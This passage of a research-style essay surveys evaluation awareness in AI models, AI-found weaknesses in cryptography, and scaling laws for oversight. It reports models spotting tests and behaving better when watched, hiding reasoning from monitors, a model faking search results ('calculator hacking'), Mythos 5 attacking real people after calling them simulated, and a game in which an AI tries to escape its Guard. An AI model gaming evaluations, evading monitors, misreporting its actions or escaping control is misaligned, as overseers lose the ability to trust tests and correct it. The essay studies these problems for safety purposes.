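Anthropic ran a behavioural test when it compared how often its models tried to leave a sandbox. In such a test, testers repeatedly put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. This is a safeguard because a developer who sees a bad result can retrain the model or delay its release. But the count is informative only if the model would behave the same way when nobody was testing it. *A framework for eval awareness* (2026) treats this as a core requirement of any evaluation.

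Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and it comes from ordinary attention to context. A good assistant notices when an invoice comes from a company that doesn't exist, and it can notice in the same way that a whole scenario is staged. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists models' "limited ability to game evaluations" among the properties that make current oversight work and may not last.

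Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. If it misbehaves at rate a in the tests it recognises and at rate b otherwise, the testers will measure a rate of

m = ra + (1 − r)b.

Testers want to know b, the rate at which the model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which they hope is also the rate in real use. They see only m, the rate across all tests. If m is 1% and the model recognises no tests, b is 1%. If it recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those, b is 5%. If it recognises 96%, b could be as high as 25%. But if recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, b is still 1%, however many tests it recognises.

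### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first systematic benchmark of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work, with a best score of 0.95.

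*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts. Scores for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model beat its older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, close to the human figure from 2025, but the two studies used different transcripts.

The results also depend on details that have little to do with awareness. A set of questions that works well for one company's models can lower the scores of another company's models by up to 0.08. All the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so some of their apparent ability to recognise tests may come from recognising a writing style.

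Li and colleagues treat this measure as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. Asking may make the model more suspicious, but this doesn't change the AUROC if suspicion rises equally for tests and real use. The measure would miss awareness in a model that answered dishonestly, and nobody has tested whether models do this.

### Reading the model's reasoning

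Testers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This shows whether the idea comes up unprompted, and requires access only to that reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling. The gap doesn't prove that the model was hiding its awareness, since people also notice many things they don't mention.

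Written reasoning may also become less revealing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. A model capable of this could easily recognise a test without writing anything down.

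### Training a classifier on internal activity

A third measure uses the model's internal activity. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, one that resembles a test and one that resembles real use, and record its activity at each layer. They subtract the average activity for the real-use prompts from the average for the test prompts, which gives a direction. They can then score a new prompt by how far the activity it produces lies along that direction. This simple classifier, called a probe, doesn't depend on what the model writes.

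*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a probe distinguished tests from real use with a best AUROC above 0.7. In the one family with checkpoints from different stages of training, the signal was present after the first stage and grew stronger with training on example answers.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. It may respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as exam-style wording. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders.

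### The power law and its failure to replicate

A 2025 study used probes to ask whether larger models are more aware. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built each probe from 203 pairs of prompts, tested it on 400 others and kept the result from the best layer. They reported that awareness follows a power law, which has the form

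|AUROC − 0.5| = kNᵃ,

where N is the number of parameters and k and a are constants. They proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

The evidence for the law was thin. The paper shows a smoothed trend line through the points but gives no exponent or measure of fit. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the left side of the law can't exceed 0.5, and a rising power law must fail at some model size. Larger models also usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to score high by luck. Changing the conversation template substantially changed one model's score. The team also left out the Qwen models, citing possible exposure to test data, and the appendix shows that awareness in those models didn't rise with size.

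In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the same kind of probe to more model sizes within each family, including Qwen, and also asked each model directly.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
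| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family follows a rising power law. Qwen's scores go up and down, and Gemma's fall with size on both measures. Two checks for memorisation found no sign that exposure to the test questions explained the results. Manek showed that the trend isn't general enough to forecast from, though it may still hold among the original 15 models, which he didn't test.

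The table also shows that a model can have a high probe score and still answer at about chance when asked. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has the highest probe score in its family but does slightly worse than chance when asked. Among Manek's other models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama has the highest probe score of all, 0.873, and answers at about chance.

There is stronger evidence for a separate finding, that newer models are better at spotting tests. The scores of Google's models, for instance, rose from 0.76 to 0.87 on *EvalDetectBench*. But successive releases differ in training as well as size, so we can't tell from this trend which of the two matters.

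### Reports on the models of late 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes how several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

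The 96% figure is the share of tests in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it. If the model wondered about this just as often in real work, it would be suspicious but unable to tell tests from real use. To measure how well it can tell them apart, testers would also need the equivalent rate for real use.

Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity to find transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results as 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's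 behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious omission, because without those estimates a reader can't work out how far to adjust the other test results.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

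### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can notice that it is being tested and not change its behaviour, just as a driver already within the speed limit doesn't slow down for a camera. To find out whether noticing affects behaviour, researchers keep the task the same and change whether the model believes it is a test.

The easiest way to make a model aware of a test is to tell it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

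All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave too well in tests.

A small experiment suggests that the most recent models may react more to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark that measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's results, since the line also hinted at what the benchmark was for. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

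Researchers can also change whether a model believes it is being tested, by strengthening or weakening the internal activity that a probe has linked to tests. Abdelnabi and Salem's *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* developed this method for reasoning models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research described results in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

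According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even then, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without the intervention. Changing a model's internal activity may also affect its other beliefs, so these experiments give only a rough idea of how it would behave unobserved.

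A model's behaviour also depends on the kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes remarked that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. A single awareness score would combine these two beliefs, which have opposite implications.

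What a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour. During AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has called the scenario fake.

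Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the tests.

### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, an AI simulator drafts several versions of each step in a scenario, a copy of the model under test criticises the drafts, and the simulator continues with the most realistic one. The second runs coding tests inside the kind of software that real coding agents use. Both methods made the tests more realistic, and they compared well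 with using the same computing power for more tests. Skill at spotting fakes lets a model defeat these tests, but it should also make the model a better critic and so help to improve them.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. This is a problem for testers because tests of rare and serious misbehaviour often need an implausible coincidence, such as a model finding an unguarded password just when it has a reason to steal it.

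OpenAI has gone further by building tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Since the user's words are real, the new model sees few signs that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test as an evaluation, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was at most 2.6 times the rate for real ones, or about 14%.

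The team also checked its forecasts against what happened after release, which few safety tests allow. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the simulation could be compared with tests made of deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time.

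Its estimates of exact rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect they can fix.

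Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a judge to pick the real transcript from a pair. At first, the judge mistook the imitation for the real transcript 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only network access.

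Simulations are unlikely to catch very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with powers that no earlier model had. Developers still need staged tests for these cases, and the experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether misbehaviour in such tests is meaningful evidence.

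### Checks on real use

Developers can also watch what models do outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. OpenAI has also started to track the gap between tests and real use that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Real use can't look staged, but monitoring may find a problem only after it has done damage, and a model may change its behaviour because it is being monitored. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

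Outside evaluators can do much less of this. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to spot large differences between models. To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, evaluators need access to its internals, which Apollo Research (2026) has asked companies to provide.

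## Mathematical ability and cryptography

Skill at writing, drawing or programming doesn't help a model guess a secret key, so cryptography was long the natural example of a defence that a model couldn't defeat. A typical key is 128 random bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion billion years to try them all. A more capable model would guess no better, because random bits follow no pattern.

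That calculation assumes that trying every key is the best attack. Mathematical skill can find a better one.

### Hardness assumptions

A browser and a bank's website have usually never shared a secret, so they can't start with a common key. They rely on public-key cryptography, in which each public key has a matching private key. The public key contains enough information to work out the private one, and the only protection is the amount of computation this takes.

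In RSA, a public-key system from 1978, the public key includes the product of two prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. A small product such as 3,233 is quick to factor into 53 × 61, but nobody has published a method that could factor a product of more than 600 digits in a useful time on today's computers.

A hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no efficient method exists for solving a problem such as factoring large numbers. As with a CAPTCHA, cryptographers can often prove that a system is as hard to break as the underlying problem is to solve, but not that the problem itself is hard. Proving that factoring is hard would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

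Confidence that factoring is hard comes mostly from failed attempts to do it efficiently. Mathematicians have studied the problem for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Their failure is the basis for an inability argument about a whole profession, and that argument covers only the people and machines that have tried so far.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

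In October 2026, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption that had similar support. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with *n* variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in the problem names up to three variables, for example "A is true, B is false or C is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy every condition or show that none exist. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(δn) steps. Better algorithms could shrink the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to *n*.

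The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its proof came with a computer-checked version. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), using an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. The exponent in the running time for 3-SAT now grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

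Finding the key that produced an encrypted message can be written as a 3-SAT problem, so the new algorithms apply to encryption in principle. But a guarantee about how running time grows is little help in predicting the time needed for a problem of a particular size. An algorithm that takes 2^(100n / log₂ n) steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, yet with 1,000 variables it would take about 2^10,000 steps, compared with 2^1,000 for trying every combination. It would be faster only above about 10³⁰ variables.

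Translating a cipher into logic also makes the problem much larger. If a cipher with a 128-bit key becomes a formula with 20,000 variables, even an algorithm that took only 2^√n steps for n variables would need about 2¹⁴¹ steps and so be slower than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

Encryption never depended on the hypothesis. The hypothesis was about the worst case, so it implied only that some logic problems are very hard, whereas encryption needs a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Factoring has had algorithms faster than exponential for decades, and RSA's users have coped by choosing longer keys. The refutation is more worrying because it raises doubts about the evidence that factoring is hard. Researchers had trusted the hypothesis largely because many capable people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which is also the main reason to trust factoring.

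### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has already found weaknesses in cryptography itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

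Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the system and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. A modest speed-up like the one against AES is harder to verify. A computer can check the proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

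In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing the software that runs an algorithm would not remove them.

The companies did not name the algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

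According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are newer algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies had planned to finish moving their systems to these standards "several years out". They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

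Three days before, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies had said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then confirmed the news. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and said that it concerned algorithms currently in use. He declined to identify them or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

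The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so outsiders can't repeat whatever checks it made. Still, a second government's experts have endorsed the result, and two companies have rearranged years of work because of it. Secrecy gives defenders time, but probably not much, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too.

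### Gradual wear and sudden loss

Cryptography normally weakens slowly. Each time computers double in speed, an attacker can search twice as many keys in the same time, which reduces security by one bit. If speed doubled every two years, a system that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break would need 56 years to become as weak as one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps today. Designers can plan for that by choosing longer keys.

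A mathematical discovery can remove many bits of security in a day. The table shows how long an attack would take at a trillion steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 billion billion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 billion years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38,000 years |
| 2⁶⁰ | 13 days |

The joint statement gives no figures that would show how serious these weaknesses are. A weakness that cut the work of breaking an algorithm from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major research result but would endanger nobody, while one that cut it to 2⁶⁰ would make the algorithm useless.

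A student who rewords an essay removes the watermark from only that essay, but if somebody published a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, everyone who used the affected algorithm would lose its protection at once, including people who had configured everything correctly. Attackers could run the published method as an ordinary program, without a powerful model. The defender might see no decline in security beforehand, since practical attacks could fail every time until somebody found the method.

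### Spare algorithms

People can recover from such a loss if they have another algorithm that depends on a different mathematical problem. In this case they do, largely because governments were already worried about quantum computers. SMBlog recounts that the NSA began to worry about them around 2015, when no carefully examined replacements existed. NIST then ran an open competition and released its first post-quantum standards in 2024. If AI models had found the same weaknesses in 2016, the companies would have had no finished standards to switch to.

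Willison (2026) quotes Green as saying in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it undermines all the hard problems. Several of the replacements use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and in November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems on such grids. The joint statement describes the December weaknesses as unrelated.

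CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. It also needs a large quantum computer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

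The lattice result makes longer keys, the usual remedy, less effective. CIRG writes that if designers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether this will make real systems easier to break. It still recommends continuing the switch from the older systems, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources.

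Mathematical skill can also support a cryptographic assumption. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, which are less efficient than structured ones but give an attacker less regularity to exploit. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind these systems. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both. Like layers around a sandbox, hybrids help most when their parts are unlikely to fail together. The group therefore wants NIST to standardise more algorithms based on different mathematical problems, even if they are slower.

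A spare algorithm is useful only if people can install it. Crypto agility is cryptographers' term for the ability to replace one algorithm with another, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm. A browser can update itself overnight, but a car or a satellite may have its algorithm built into a chip. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA warns organisations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection that they may later have to replace the hardware. For systems that can't switch yet, the agency suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a possible stopgap.

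The official timetables are much slower than the two companies'. A US order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Britain expects organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and the NCSC's *pqc migration roadmap unveiled* sets 2035 for everything else. The NCSC has not changed these dates, though Whitehouse stressed that they aren't optional.

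Many people will switch to post-quantum encryption without noticing. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will get the rest. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies support a faster switch.

### Messages already recorded

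Switching algorithms protects new messages but not old ones that an attacker has already copied, because the sender can't re-encrypt the attacker's copies. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a way to read it appears. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA believes adversaries are already doing this.

Suppose an organisation needs *y* years to switch, its messages have to stay secret for *x* years, and somebody will break the old algorithm *z* years from now. A message sent just before the switch must stay secret until x + y years from now, so the organisation has a problem if

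x + y > z.

If switching takes three years and the break comes in 15, only messages that must stay secret for more than 12 years are at risk. If AI brings the break forward to five years from now, that threshold falls to two years.

Most people have few secrets that need protecting for decades. SMBlog notes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, while almost nobody will care about an old shopping history. In an older article by The Record, the NCSC argued that storing huge amounts of data for decades is worthwhile only for very valuable information. That argument assumes a long wait, however. An attacker who expects to read the data within a few years would spend less on storage, and more of the data would still be worth reading.

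### AI safeguards that rest on cryptography

C2PA's signed provenance records depend on public-key signatures. If somebody broke the signature algorithm, they could attach a valid-looking, backdated record to a fake photograph. Genuine old records would also become weaker evidence, because a viewer couldn't tell them from new forgeries. The owner of an archive can prevent this by having a trusted party timestamp the records with a newer algorithm, but only if this is done before the old algorithm is broken.

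A text watermark's secret key is less exposed to this kind of attack when the scheme publishes no matching key from which an attacker could compute it. The attacker would instead have to find a weakness in the function that uses the key. They could then put a company's watermark on text that its model never wrote. Removing a watermark doesn't require the key, since rewording the text already works.

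Developers can also encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, when they store them or send them between data centres. Anyone who obtained readable weights could run the model without its developer's monitoring or filters. A thief who copied an encrypted transfer today might read it later if the encryption were broken. The model would be old by then and worth less commercially, but it could still do whatever harm it was capable of when new. Encryption in storage doesn't protect weights while a model is running, because the computer ordinarily has to decrypt them first. An intruder who takes control of that computer can copy them without solving any mathematical problem.

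## Whether the decline of a defence can be predicted from scale

Cryptographers can plan for faster computers but not for new methods of attack. A scaling law could show roughly when to replace other safeguards, provided they weaken at a steady pace. But "scale" can mean at least four things, and each supports a different kind of forecast.

### Four meanings of scale

Model size, the number of parameters, is most informative when a developer has trained several sizes in the same way, so that little else differs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compares three monitors from one model family, which read other models' reasoning for signs of cheating on mathematics problems. Larger monitors caught more cheating, but going from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters added little. The study of persuasive messages also found diminishing returns from size. Such results can help a developer choose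 between versions of one model, but they are a poor guide to another company's model.

Computing power per task, the amount an attacker or defender uses on a single job, helps to forecast what somebody could do with the same model and more computing power. In the sandbox tests, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the escape rate by about the same amount, so a tester could estimate what an attacker with more computing power would achieve. Ignoring this kind of scale can distort other measurements. AISI reports that raising the limits on agents' computing power changed how capable they appeared and how fast the best models seemed to improve.

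Comparing model generations helps predict when a defence will fail. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If other skills spread as quickly, then about half a year after the newest closed models become able to defeat a defence, anyone will be able to download a model that can too.

Such trends can speed up, though. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months or faster. By May 2026, AISI described a doubling time of a few months, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 8, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

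When models are used for both attack and defence, the gap between the attacker's and defender's capabilities may matter more than how capable either one is. A monitor that improves every year can still become less effective if the models it watches improve faster. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, stronger models were harder to catch.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn the capability gap into a forecast. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, usually the more capable of the two, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess organisations use to rank players. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

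p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The chance is 24% at a gap of 200 points and 1% at a gap of 800.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then asked how general ability, g, translates into skill at the game, and proposed a line with a plateau at each end:

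- skill = E₁ when g is below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂ when g is above g₂

A player whose general ability is below g₁ can't really play, so a little more ability doesn't help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the player already plays perfectly, as most adults do at noughts and crosses, so extra ability makes no difference.

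The Guard's chance of winning depends heavily on the slope α. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have the same slope and are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. If the Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher, a slope of 1 means the Guard wins 9% of the time. With a slope of 0.25, the gap in skill is only 100 points and the Guard wins 36% of the time. With a slope of 2, it wins 1% of the time.

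Engels and colleagues checked how ratings change with model capability in a simple counting game. Players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it. Ratings were roughly flat among the weakest models, rose among better ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

Because of the lower plateau, a defence's record so far can be misleading. If every model tested is below g₁, the defence will look unaffected by progress until models cross that threshold.

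### Why the game matters

The team then ran four games that resemble parts of real oversight, using up to 14 models. The table's last column gives the estimated success rate when the overseen system is 400 general points above the first Guard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
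| Mafia | Find the one hidden culprit among the players | Both improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden deliberately in a program | Houdinis improved quickly, Guards slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate's figure of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so debate's figure looks better next to theirs than it should.

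Wargames has the lowest success rate even though only the Guards gained much from greater ability, evidently because they start a long way behind. The slope measures how fast each side improves but not where it starts, so a developer who knew only that the Guards were improving faster would be far too optimistic about this game.

The steep slope for Houdinis in Backdoor Code probably overstates the danger. More capable Houdinis were better at writing hidden faults that worked, but Guards caught working faults about equally often whichever model wrote them. The slope therefore reflects programming ability more than stealth, and it should flatten when nearly every attempt produces a working fault. It could also steepen if later models learn to hide faults better, though the models in this study showed no sign of doing so.

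The success rates come from nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

Adding steps doesn't always help. Suppose again that both slopes are 1 and that equally able players are evenly matched. One check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. If two checks cover 200 points each, each check succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed 6% of the time. But if the rules give the Guard a 400-point advantage, a single check across the full gap succeeds 50% of the time, and two 200-point checks both succeed 58% of the time. Nesting can therefore improve a game that already favours the overseer, but it can't overcome the disadvantage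 in one that favours the other side.

All four success rates are extrapolated to a 400-point gap. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. A plateau just outside that range would change the results. The Houdinis had also been told to misbehave, and a model that had practised misbehaving might do better. The ranking of the games is probably more reliable than the percentages, although it too depends on rules the researchers chose.

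### Model size and robustness

A larger model might be harder to fool because it understands more. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and genuine email. An attack succeeded if altering the text made a classifier mislabel something it had previously labelled correctly.

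Among models not trained against attacks, the larger ones were more resistant on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In the one test with chat models, larger models resisted more attacks, but Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had received.

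Attack success rose much more smoothly with the attacker's computing power. Training a classifier on examples of attacks also reliably made attacks less successful. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

To compare the two sides, the team calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the results lie near straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, which means that

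A = cDˢ,

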